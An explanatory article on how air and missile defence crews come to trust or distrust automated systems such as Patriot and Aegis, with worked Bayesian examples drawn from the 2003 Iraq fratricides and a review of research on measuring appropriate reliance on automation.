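# Operator trust in AI-assisted air and missile defence

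## How an air or missile defence engagement works, and what the operator does

Air and missile defence means finding aircraft, drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles in flight and destroying the hostile ones before they reach their targets. Radars and computers do most of the finding, and some systems can also fire without a human order, but a crew still watches the screens and is responsible for every shot. Operator trust is how far the crew expect the system to help them when they cannot check everything it reports. A crew that trusts the system too much may shoot down a friendly aircraft that the computer has marked as hostile, while one that trusts it too little may hesitate and let a real missile through.

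Much of the public record concerns two American systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Patriot began as an anti-aircraft weapon, and newer versions can also engage ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle before diving on a target. Eighteen countries operate it, according to *Patriot*, an overview from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Aegis does similar work aboard ships. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats the two as a natural comparison because the systems are similar but the services govern them differently.

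### One object, from detection to intercept

The Army's *Patriot Air Defense System* describes a Patriot battery as having a radar, a control station in a truck-mounted shelter, and eight launchers. The control station holds the weapons computer and the crew's consoles. Several batteries report to a battalion headquarters, where a tactical director and an assistant sit at two more consoles. The director talks to the brigade above on a voice circuit for identifying objects as friendly or hostile, and the assistant uses a separate circuit for deciding whether to engage them.

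Suppose an object enters the area this battery is searching. The radar transmits energy and receives echoes, and software has to pick the object's echo out of noise, weather and any jamming. The crew can't see the object yet. At this stage they control the search and the radar's measures against jamming.

Repeated echoes from what seems to be the same object become a track, the system's running record of the object's position, speed and assigned identity. The crew then works only with the track, which may not correspond to a real object because radar interference can also produce tracks. Aegis crews can activate a setting that removes tracks from the display when they match preset criteria for false ones, such as weather clutter. If a real aircraft matched those criteria, it would not appear on the display, and this error would be harder to notice than a false track.

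The next step is classification, which means deciding what kind of object the track represents. Much of the information comes from how the object flies, and *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), a U.S. Army field manual, describes the main differences. A ballistic missile burns its rocket only in the early part of the flight and then follows a ballistic path, like a thrown stone. A cruise missile has an air-breathing engine, as an aeroplane does, and may fly very low. Drones are hard to classify because armies use them for reconnaissance, for attack and as decoys that imitate something else. The operator sees the software's classification as a label and can query the system for the data behind it, which the Army has encouraged in training since 2003.

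Identification is the separate step of deciding who the object belongs to. Software or an operator marks the track as friendly, hostile or unknown based on its location, speed, electronic emissions and response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The defender sends this query as a coded radio signal, and a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft should send back the right code.

A correct transponder reply is good evidence that a contact is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy. A friendly transponder may have failed or hold an out-of-date code, or the defender's own equipment may be faulty. R. Stephen Howard, in a 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues, warned officers of this and advised them to bring as many other units as possible to bear on a silent contact. If time was short, however, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".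 Under this advice, officers short of time would treat a silent contact as an enemy, although its silence is no stronger evidence than before.

People have the most to add after the radar has detected and classified an object. In the diagram of the Patriot decision cycle in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), they then use outside information and context to decide whether the object is hostile and a valid target. That information might be a flight plan, a warning from headquarters or a pilot's radio call, none of which the battery's radar can supply. Hawley is an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who has worked on Patriot and related systems for more than 35 years.

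Once some tracks count as hostile, the system evaluates the threat from each. According to the U.S. Army manual, Patriot's software works out which targets are hostile and threatening, ranks them in the order the battery should engage them, and shows the operators the result. A missile one minute from an airfield would normally rank above an aircraft flying away from it. The operator can override any engagement decision the software then makes.

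Assigning a weapon depends mostly on geometry. The Patriot computer selects a launcher and calculates the missile's first turn after launch. On a warship, the choice may include guns as well as missiles. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a U.S. military specification, calls this step threat-to-weapon pairing, which can be manual, semi-automatic or automatic.

The computer launches a missile by sending a command to the launcher over optical fibre or radio. It needs an operator's approval to do this in semi-automatic mode, but not in automatic mode. The radar picks up the missile in flight, and the computer steers it near the target, where the missile's own seeker locks on. Older Patriot missiles explode close to the target, while the newer PAC-3 missile strikes it directly. Besides choosing the mode, the crew can keep the launchers on standby, which prevents a shot even in automatic mode, and an operator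 can still abort a missile after launch.

Last, the crew has to judge whether the shot worked and whether to fire again. A track that breaks up does not prove that the warhead was destroyed, because an explosion close to an incoming missile can redirect it or break it apart and leave the warhead intact. *Patriot Air Defense System* gives this weakness as the reason PAC-3 hits its target directly. The uncertainty also affects trust, because crews who cannot tell a kill from a near miss have a poor record from which to learn how good their system is.

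### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation

The same chain can involve a person at almost every step or at very few. Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot's modes with their Aegis equivalents, function by function. Their sources date from 1987, 1991 and 2003, so the comparison is a guide to how engineers designed the two systems and may miss later software. In the table below, an Aegis "doctrine" is a set of conditions paired with an action. When the crew has switched a doctrine on, the computer carries out the action if a track meets the conditions.

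| Function | Patriot | Aegis | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification by hand | Manual identification | Manual identification | Evaluates the track and assigns an identity |
| Identification by software | Automatic identification mode | IFF and Identification doctrines, with Drop-Track to clear false tracks | Monitors the identities that the software assigns |
| Recommended engagement | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine | Orders each shot |
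| Engagement without an order | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine | Can halt a shot |

"Manual" in this comparison refers only to identification. Auto SM (Standard Missile) ends with a notice to the user, who must then engage by hand, even though its name suggests automatic fire. Auto-Special is the setting that fires automatically.

Patriot crews also choose the identification mode and the engagement mode separately, and knowing both gives a better picture of human control than knowing either one alone. A crew may run automatic identification with semi-automatic engagement. Someone then approves every shot, but software has labelled the track "hostile", and the approval adds a check only if that person looks at the evidence for the label. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 Patriot incidents, an operator in semi-automatic mode confirmed an engagement of a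 wrongly identified track.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten levels of automation, which run from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the operator. Semi-automatic engagement fits level five, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. Automatic engagement fits level six, where the operator has a limited time to veto. Although the levels are adjacent, if the crew does nothing because it is distracted or unsure, the battery does not fire in semi-automatic mode but does in automatic mode.

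Hawley and colleagues describe a Patriot operator's switch from semi-automatic to automatic mode as handing control to the computer. The operator is left with supervisory control, which means monitoring an automated process and stepping in when needed. Hawley criticises Patriot's support for this job because the automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the engagement logic while it runs. The right to stop a shot is of limited use when the operator has had so little influence on what led up to it.

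People still shape automatic engagements beforehand. Sari (2026) argues that even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, neither identifying nor selecting the target is fully automated, because people set criteria that limit the possible targets. In Patriot and Aegis, those criteria are the parameters a track must meet before the system fires. A mistake in the parameters is a human mistake, but it applies to every track that meets them, and the operator at the console when it is discovered may have had no part in making it.

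The operator rarely works alone, so "the operator" is shorthand for several people who see different parts of the situation. In *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense*, Calfee and Rowe modelled the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser, the room from which the crew directs the ship in combat, as a team whose work depends on skill, experience, fatigue and the number of aircraft.

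### Why ballistic missiles push crews towards automatic mode

An engineer at one of Patriot's main contractors told Hawley that the system's automatic engagement logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else flew at that altitude, and commanders in a nuclear war would have tolerated a great deal of risk. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more crowded and ambiguous air, where Hawley considers mistakes of classification and identification much more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

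Ballistic missiles leave operators much less time than aircraft do. For example, a missile at 1,500 metres a second covers 100 kilometres in a little over a minute, while an aircraft at 250 metres a second takes almost seven minutes. Hawley criticises how the Army used Patriot's automatic mode, but he accepts that a ballistic missile engagement is too complex and too short for people to take a direct part in each step. When many missiles arrive together, operators have even less time for each decision. Hawley says such a saturation attack clearly requires near-autonomous operation, and he warns that operators who supervise too closely could be unable to cope. Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and by 2002 Army guidance had made it the default.

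Speed is only part of the explanation, because a ballistic missile is also easier to identify than an aircraft. If the software has classified it correctly, a ballistic missile heading towards a defended city is very unlikely to be friendly. Classification settles much less for aircraft, since the enemy and an ally may fly the same type and an airliner may cross the same area. Identity then depends on IFF, flight plans and reports from other units, and fixed rules handle this evidence badly when it is incomplete or contradictory. Hawley calls the algorithms "brittle" because they cannot handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably. Automatic fire is therefore more likely to be wrong against aircraft, and the case for using it is weaker because a person usually has time to resolve the ambiguity.

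Cruise missiles fly low, so a ground radar may detect them late, and they move much as aircraft do. A crew facing one can have little time to decide, as in the missile case, and be unsure what the object is, as in the aircraft case.

A crew may face several kinds of target at once. In its 1997 manual, the U.S. Army already expected ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, drones, aircraft and electronic warfare in a single air battle. One compromise is to fire automatically only at ballistic missiles, and Hawley describes batteries that operated this way in 2003. This protects aircraft only if the software classifies targets correctly. If it reports a ballistic missile that does not exist, the automatic process still runs, as it did before one of that year's shootdowns.

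### Rule-based automation and machine learning

Most fielded air defence systems have long run on rules that people wrote. An engineer might have the computer label any track diving steeply and fast towards a radar as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar signals. A person can read such a rule, even a bad one, to find out why a track received its label and predict how the system will label a similar track. In machine learning, engineers supply many examples, often with the right answers attached, and training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit them. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, describe such systems as able to learn and make predictions from data without explicit programming. Nobody writes the resulting test down, and how well it works depends on how closely the examples resemble what the radar detects in service. The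 choice between written rules and machine learning does not determine whether a person or the computer decides to fire. Patriot's automatic mode can launch a missile on written rules alone, while a learned classifier may only advise the operator. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study that draws its examples from air defence, describes pre-programmed ranges of action as the current basis of autonomous functions and machine learning as a potential future one.

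### Trust, reliance and their errors

Trust is an operator's attitude that a system will help achieve a goal in an uncertain situation. John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review *Trust in Automation* defines it similarly. A Patriot operator who expects the computer's missile warnings to be right trusts it, even when no warning comes. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving the system to act. The operator relies on Patriot by ordering a shot because of a "hostile" label, or by leaving automatic mode on. Operators often rely on systems they trust, but with seconds left and no other source of information, they may also rely on a label they do not much trust.

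Lee and See also describe calibration, the match between an operator's trust and the system's actual reliability in the situation at hand. A well-calibrated operator readily accepts missile warnings when the radar picture is clean and questions them when a neighbouring radar is causing interference. The same software may be excellent against a lone ballistic missile and poor in crowded airspace, so a crew cannot use its overall accuracy to decide how much to trust it in a particular situation. Hawley likewise writes that trust in such a system will always be situation-specific.

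In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two ways people can misjudge when to rely on automation. Misuse is relying on automation where it should not be trusted, as when a crew leaves automatic engagement on while friendly aircraft cross an area that the rules handle badly. Disuse is rejecting, ignoring or switching off automation that would have helped, as when a crew holds fire on a correctly classified missile because the last three alarms were false. Both terms describe how people rely on automation, whatever the outcome. Misuse may cause no harm if no friendly aircraft happens to match the rule, and a crew with well-calibrated trust will sometimes fire in error because even a reliable system is occasionally wrong.

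Automation bias, the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own checking, is one route to misuse. An operator shows it when they see the word "hostile" and never look at the altitude reading that contradicts it. Kahn and colleagues apply the term to over-reliance in general, but the narrower sense is more useful.

Relying on the software can lead to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, such as firing at an airliner that the software has labelled as an attacking aircraft. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert, such as missing a drone that the software has removed from the display as clutter. Commission errors are easier to study because a missile launch produces data and usually leads to an inquiry. When a missed drone hits its target, the event may be recorded as a successful enemy attack, without anyone asking whether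 the crew could have seen the drone.

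## How much trust a system deserves, worked out in numbers

Suppose a battery's software marks a track as a ballistic missile. The chance that the label is right depends on how well the software separates missiles from aircraft and on how many of each are in the sky. That mix can change within an hour, and the trust the system deserves changes with it, even though the software stays the same.

### From a hit rate to the chance that an alarm is right

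The calculation needs three numbers. The hit rate, h, is the share of hostile objects that the software marks as hostile. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of friendly objects that it wrongly marks as hostile. The base rate, b, is the share of hostile objects among all the objects the system sees. Bayes' rule combines them into the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of the system's "hostile" calls that are correct:

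PPV = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

The top line counts the true alarms, and the bottom line adds the false ones. The ratio of true to false alarms equals the ratio of hostile to friendly objects times h/f. If the hit rate is 99% and the false alarm rate is one in 1,000, h/f is 990, so an alarm multiplies the odds that an object is hostile by 990. That makes the object almost certainly hostile if the odds were even beforehand, but may leave doubt if they were very low.

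People often leave out the starting odds, a mistake known as base rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with breast cancer screening. A mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. But only 1% of the women screened have cancer, so about 7% of those who test positive once have the disease. Even physicians often put that figure at 80%. An operator who has heard that a system is "99% accurate" could easily make the same mistake about an alarm. Counting cases instead of combining percentages makes the mistake less likely.

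### Iraq in 2003

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the invasion of Iraq. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (individual flights). The board puts the ratio of friendly aircraft flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1, although 41,000 divided by nine is about 4,560.

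The full report remains secret and the public summary gives no false alarm rate, so the rates here are assumptions for illustration. If the software detects 99% of missiles and raises one false alarm per 1,000 friendly sorties, it produces about 8.9 true alarms from the nine missiles and 41 false alarms from the 41,000 sorties. Only 18% of the alarms are correct, although both error rates sound low.

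Raising the hit rate to 100% would leave the figure at 18%, because nearly all the errors come from friendly aircraft. The false alarm rate matters far more. For half the alarms to be right, the software could raise only one false alarm in about 4,600 sorties. For nine in ten to be right, it could raise only one false alarm in the whole month. The Defense Science Board estimates that, with 60 Patriot fire units deployed, there may have been millions of occasions when a unit could observe a friendly aircraft, so even very rare failures could lead to fratricide.

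The actual record was better than this illustration. Patriot crews fired at coalition aircraft in two incidents, so nine of the eleven engagements, or 82%, were against real missiles. That figure covers only cases where crews fired, so it leaves out any false alarms that crews or headquarters stopped. Two incidents are also too few to establish a rate.

### When an alarm justifies a shot

An alarm that is probably wrong can still justify a shot. Let p be the probability that the object is hostile, F the cost of shooting a friend and M the cost of letting a threat through. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the crew does harm only if the object is friendly. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × M. Firing is the cheaper choice when:

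p > F / (F + M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The Iraqi alarms, at 18%, fall well short of it. A crew that fired at every one would shoot down 41 friendly aircraft to stop about nine missiles. If a missed missile is ten times as bad as a lost aircraft, the threshold drops to one in eleven, about 9%, and firing at the same alarms is justified. Firing at every alarm would then do as much harm as losing about 42 aircraft (the 41 shot down, plus the small chance of a missile that raised no alarm), while holding fire every time would do as much harm as losing 90.

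The answer changes when missing a missile is about 4.6 times as bad as losing an aircraft. Two officers could therefore agree on everything about the software and still disagree about whether to fire. M also varies from missile to missile. One heading for open desert may do almost no harm, while one carrying a chemical warhead towards a port could kill thousands of people. According to the Defense Science Board, concern about chemical warheads led the coalition to aim for high-altitude intercepts in 2003, which suggests that planners thought missing a missile would be very harmful.

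The rule is ordinary decision theory, and doctors face a similar threshold when they decide whether a disease is likely enough to treat. The rule omits the price of the interceptor and the chance that the shot misses. More seriously, it omits the option of waiting for more evidence, which a crew often has when the track may be an aircraft but rarely when it may be a ballistic missile.

### The same system in a missile raid

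Now suppose the same software faces a raid of 100 missiles with 20 friendly aircraft nearby. It raises 99 true alarms and, on average, 0.02 false ones, or one false alarm in every fifty such raids. More than 99.9% of the alarms are correct. Holding fire would make sense only if shooting down a friendly aircraft were nearly 5,000 times as bad as letting a missile through.

Patriot's operating protocol in 2003 suited this second situation. The Defense Science Board describes it as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software, and says that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the expected situation did not arise because the coalition quickly gained control of the air, so the batteries faced few missiles and a great many allied aircraft. That mix of traffic made the protocol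 dangerous.

The Defense Science Board expected later wars to combine the two situations, with Patriot engaging missiles and aircraft at the same time. If 100 missiles arrived during a month with 41,000 friendly sorties, 71% of alarms would be right. But that average would be a poor guide at any particular moment. If all the missiles came in one salvo, almost every alarm in those few minutes would be right, and almost every one in the rest of the month would be wrong.

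The same is true of the 18% for Iraq, which is an average over 30 days. Suppose headquarters has just reported a launch towards the battery, and the crew gives a new track a 50% chance of being a missile before the software labels it. An alarm then raises the probability to 99.9%. If a working warning network has reported no launch, the probability after the same alarm is below the 18% average. The crew needs this outside information to know how much to trust the label, even when the software is working as it did in testing.

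### What an operator's check adds

So far, the crew has either fired at every alarm or ignored every alarm. The table adds an operator who examines each alarm, catches 80% of the false ones and wrongly vetoes 5% of the real threats. The operator is the same in both situations.

| | Iraq, 2003 | Missile raid |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile missiles | 9 | 100 |
| Friendly sorties | 41,000 | 20 |
| True alarms | 8.9 | 99 |
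| False alarms | 41 | 0.02 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 18% | 99.98% |
| False engagements after the check | 8.2 | 0.004 |
| Real threats wrongly vetoed | 0.4 | 5 |
| Share of approved shots that are right | 51% | 99.996% |

In Iraq the operator prevents about 33 false engagements and lets through less than half a missile on average. The check does more good than harm unless a missed missile is more than about 74 times as harmful as engaging a friendly aircraft. An operator this good makes the system much safer over Iraq, but still not safe, because only about half of the approved shots are right.

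In the raid, the operator's vetoes let five missiles through and save an expected 0.016 of an aircraft. To justify them, saving one aircraft would have to be worth letting more than 300 missiles through. The operator is as skilled as before, but there are so few false alarms to catch that 99.7% of the vetoed alarms are real missiles. These figures also assume that the check takes no time, so they overstate its value in the raid, where a crew has seconds for each track.

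### Why the check has to be independent

The benefit in Iraq depends on the operator catching 80% of the false alarms, which requires some evidence that the software did not use. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such evidence can add in a medical example. One person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them assesses a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it using different evidence, the chance is 83.1%.

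The second flag adds almost nothing if the AI mainly summarised the X-ray that the doctor is also reading. Whatever in the image misled one of them will probably mislead the other. The same can happen at a Patriot console. Suppose radar interference has given an aircraft's track the speed and descent of a missile. An operator who checks the "missile" label against the displayed speed and descent will find that they match, because the label came from those numbers. A flight plan or a separate radar could reveal the mistake.

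The important figure is therefore how often the operator catches aircraft that the software has already misidentified. An operator who is good at recognising aircraft in general may be poor at this. If the catch rate in the Iraqi example falls from 80% to 10% and the operator still vetoes 5% of real threats, the operator's review reduces false engagements only from 41 to about 37. It raises the share of approved shots that are correct from 18% to 19%. At a catch rate of 5%, the operator vetoes real threats and false alarms at the same rate, so an approval gives no information about whether the target is hostile.

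Amin and colleagues measure shared evidence with an overlap coefficient, the fraction of the AI's cues that the human already has. It ranges from zero, when all of the AI's cues are new to the human, to one, when none are. For an operator checking a machine, the more useful measure is the fraction of the operator's cues that the machine has already used. If an operator looks at ten items and eight come from the track file the label was based on, that fraction is 80%, and only the other two items can provide an independent check.

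Shared evidence can also make people too confident. Amin and colleagues model "correlation neglect", in which a person treats the AI's recommendation as independent when it is not, and so counts the shared evidence twice. In their model, seeing the AI's signal never makes a Bayesian decision-maker do worse, but it sometimes harms the decisions of a person who double-counts, even when the signal is informative. This mathematical result comes from a simplified estimation problem, so it proves that the harm is possible but does not show how often it occurs in a control station.

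In the experiment reported in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions could consult two AI systems. They abandoned correct answers more often when both systems agreed on a wrong one. Air defence crews could make a similar error with a shared track. If one battery sends its track to another over a data link, the track appears on two displays, but it comes from only one observation.

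Asking the operator to judge before seeing the label removes the software's influence. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure of this kind by recombining more than 41,000 existing human decisions from ten datasets, in fields such as medical diagnosis and deepfake detection. A person and an AI judged each case separately, and if they disagreed, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer decided. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

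Even when people judged separately from the AI, their errors were not independent of its errors. When the AI was wrong and the first person had disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of cases. Berger and colleagues found that unaided people and the AI tended to make similar choices when the AI was wrong, presumably because some cases are misleading to anyone. In a battery, hiding the software's label would therefore stop it from influencing the operator, but a bad track could still mislead them. Hiding the label would also require a second judgment in every disagreement, which a crew under missile attack may not have time to make.

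### Measuring whether reliance is appropriate

The operator's 80% and 5% were assumptions, and a real crew's figures have to be measured. Researchers usually start with the over-reliance rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the person accepts, and the under-reliance rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the person rejects. For the operator in the example, these are 20% and 5%. Both are needed because an operator could bring under-reliance to zero by approving everything, or over-reliance to zero by vetoing everything.

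Studies count these errors differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half measured only whether the final decision matched right or wrong advice. If the software wrongly labels an aircraft as hostile and the operator fires, this method counts the shot as over-reliance, even if the operator would have fired without the label.

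Most of the other experiments record the person's own answer before showing the advice, and then count only the cases where the two differ. They report two fractions:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person switches to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps the first answer.

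A perfect user would score 1 on both RAIR and RSR. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) likewise limits its over-reliance and under-reliance rates to cases where the user and the AI initially disagree. When there are only two possible answers, its over-reliance rate is 1 − RSR and its under-reliance rate is 1 − RAIR.

Von Felten and colleagues show why the two fractions should stay separate. They asked 46 people to diagnose fictitious patients with help from two AI tools, one of which had been trained on too many cases of dengue fever. Each tool gave correct advice in exactly half of the cases. With the balanced tool, average RAIR was 0.55 and average RSR was 0.58. With the tool that kept suggesting dengue, RAIR fell to 0.12 and RSR rose to 0.75, meaning that participants were better at resisting wrong advice but much worse at accepting correct advice. Since both tools were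 equally accurate, the pattern of their errors made the difference. An air defence test that reported only the software's accuracy would miss such an effect.

Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, separates two things that the error rates mix together. Berger and colleagues apply it to advice by treating the acceptance of correct advice as a hit and the acceptance of wrong advice as a false alarm. From the two acceptance rates they calculate:

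d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The measure d′ is how well a person can tell correct advice from wrong advice, and it is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. The measure c is negative for someone generally inclined to accept advice and positive for someone inclined to reject it.

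The operator in the example is very discerning, accepting 95% of correct alarms and 20% of false ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of −0.4. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of only about 0.4. The comparison is loose, since these people had already committed to the opposite answer. Still, an operator with that lower d′ and the same c would allow about 24 false engagements in Iraq instead of eight, and veto about 27 real missiles in the raid instead of five.

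Training and better information can raise d′, while the best value of c depends on the situation. If both kinds of error are equally bad, an operator over Iraq should approve an alarm only when the additional evidence is at least 4.6 times as likely to come from a missile as from an aircraft. In the raid, the operator should approve unless that evidence favours an aircraft by almost 5,000 to 1. An operator with a fixed habit of approving or vetoing will be badly calibrated in at least one of these situations.

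A test of calibration has to cover several situations. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) proposes plotting how often people rely on a system against how often it is correct, using controlled studies with planted errors. The proposal is aimed at chatbots, but the method suits air defence better, because a track in a simulator is either a missile or not. Instructors could run a clean missile raid, a crowded sky and a period of radar interference, and compare the crew's approval rate with the software's accuracy in each. A crew that approves 95% of alarms in all three is not adjusting its reliance to the situation.

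Such tests are difficult in practice. Recording the operator's own answer first means hiding a label that is normally on the screen from the start, which changes the task. Each operator can also be shown only a limited number of planted errors. If an operator catches eight out of ten, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The published figures are a weak substitute for testing real crews, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

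### Why a trust questionnaire is no substitute

Asking operators how far they trust the system would be much easier, and their answers contain some information. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for the use of generative AI, describes a three-item trust scale whose scores change with a system's trustworthiness and predict people's intention to rely on it. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people to rate their trust in an AI assistant after every decision. After higher ratings, people switched to the AI's next answer more often, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.95. However, these correlations compare decisions grouped by level of trust, so they overstate how well a rating would predict one person's next decision.

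The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) expressed little trust in AI answers but relied on them heavily. If a hurried operator did the same, a low trust score on a questionnaire would give false reassurance that the operator was checking the labels.

Even a rating that predicted reliance perfectly would not show whether the reliance was justified. An operator's rating of nine out of ten would be about right in the missile raid and far too high over Iraq. Srinivasan and Thomason found that doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower, but the doctors with lower trust also rejected more of the correct ones. A commander could use ratings to notice that a crew's trust had collapsed after a week of false alarms, but would have to compare the crew's decisions with what the tracks really were to find out whether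 the crew was now too sceptical.

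## How operators come to trust or distrust an aid

Operators can't work out the software's accuracy for every track, so they rely on trust instead. Lee and See argue that trust helps people manage systems too complex to check in full, because they use it to decide where they can leave the checking to the machine. What operators do also depends on their self-confidence, their workload and how long they have been on watch.

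### Runs of success and the first visible error

Suppose a new operator watches the software label fifty tracks correctly. The operator now has some reason to trust the software, but less than it might seem, because software that mislabels one track in 100 would get through fifty without an error about 60% of the time. The operator also still doesn't know how the software behaves in conditions that did not arise during those fifty tracks, such as interference from a neighbouring radar.

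An aid's success also changes how people check it. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed the research in 2016 and concluded that people made more automation bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly high than with one whose accuracy varied. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes this finding as a paradox. A possible explanation is that an operator who checks fifty labels and finds no mistakes has gained nothing from the effort, and so may check the next fifty less carefully. The operator is then less likely to notice a wrong label, and the aid's record still looks perfect when errors go unnoticed.

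Many people expect a machine to perform almost perfectly before they have used it, an expectation psychologists call the perfect automation schema. An operator who believed that the software did not make mistakes has to give up that belief after the first obvious error, and may then distrust software that is right far more often than the operator is. An operator who learned only by counting would hardly react to one error. One standard rule estimates accuracy as (correct labels + 1) / (all labels + 2), which gives 98% after fifty correct labels and 96% if the next label is wrong.

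Mary Dzindolet's research group developed the idea of a perfect automation schema in the early 2000s. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies run at Cameron University to explain why people both neglect automated aids and rely on them too much. The schema can account for both, since the same high expectations lead people to rely too much on an aid before its first visible error and to reject it afterwards.

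A large drop in trust is sometimes reasonable, because machine errors tend to come in groups. Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008) designed an experiment around this problem in *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*. They studied 60 command-and-control teams, each with one human operator and two software agents, and varied how reliable the agents were. They assumed that many failures of real automation are systematic. If interference makes one aircraft look like a missile, it may do the same to every aircraft in that sector until the interference stops. The operator should then distrust missile labels in that sector but keep trusting them elsewhere, which requires knowing why the error happened.

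### Trust in the aid and confidence in oneself

Two operators may trust the software equally but use it differently if one is more confident in their own judgment. John Lee and Neville Moray found that operators did not use automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves (reported in Peters and Visser, *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, 2023). A veteran who is sure of recognising an airliner from its flight path may overrule a software label that a novice accepts, even if both consider the software fairly good.

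This comparison works well only if the operator's self-confidence is also accurate. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, gave controllers an aid for detecting conflicts, where aircraft are on course to come too close to each other. The controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than by hand, but their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect. They were also more confident about working without the aid when it was imperfect than when it was reliable. An operator who sees the software make an error may therefore become more self-confident without becoming more skilled.

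Peters and Visser argue that trust and distrust are separate attitudes that a person can hold at the same time. They base this on several studies of trust between people and trust in technology. A Patriot operator might readily act on missile warnings and also know two or three situations in which the warnings are suspect. On Peters and Visser's account, being able to recognise a reason not to rely on a particular output helps against over-reliance. Lowering the operator's general trust would not help, because it would make the operator doubt the good warnings as much as the bad ones.

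### Workload and long quiet watches

A crew with ten tracks on the screen has little time or attention for checking labels, so operators may accept the labels without trusting them any more than before. Many aids also show a conclusion without the raw data behind it, which can leave operators no way to check it. Pressure can also lead operators to reject an aid's output. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, under extreme stress, disregarded correct output from their Aegis system.

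Too little work makes it hard for operators to stay attentive. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people struggle to keep watching a display on which little happens, according to 1982 research that Hawley and colleagues cite. An air defence watch lasts much longer, and real targets can be extremely rare. In 2003, sixty Patriot fire units were in Iraq and the surrounding region, and nine missiles threatened the areas they defended. Even if two units had engaged each missile, more than forty crews would have gone through the campaign without engaging one.

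Hawley and colleagues consider this underload potentially more troublesome than overload, which designers usually look for first. A common countermeasure is to make operators keep a log, but this doesn't work well because people can write down readings without thinking about what they mean.

Loss of vigilance is different from trust. A sceptical operator can still miss a track through boredom, and no change in attitude will prevent it. But the two can reinforce each other, since someone who expects the software to raise an alarm has less reason to fight the boredom. Long periods of monitoring also weaken the knowledge an operator needs to step in. Hawley and colleagues describe a loss of skill and a loss of situational awareness, meaning the operator's grasp of what is on the screen, what it means and what will happen next. They doubt that someone whose normal duties don't make up a sensible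 job can take over effectively when the machine fails.

### Why false alarms and misses do different damage

An operator can trust the software's alarms and distrust its silence, or the reverse. Researchers call acting on an alert compliance, and false alarms mainly reduce it. In the illustrative figures for Iraq, a crew would have seen between four and five false alarms for every real missile. For each false alarm, the operator stops other work, examines the track and finds an aircraft. After enough of these, the operator reasonably concludes that the next alarm can wait. That conclusion would usually be correct over Iraq, but it becomes dangerous if the operator still puts off checking alarms when a missile raid begins and nearly every alarm is real.

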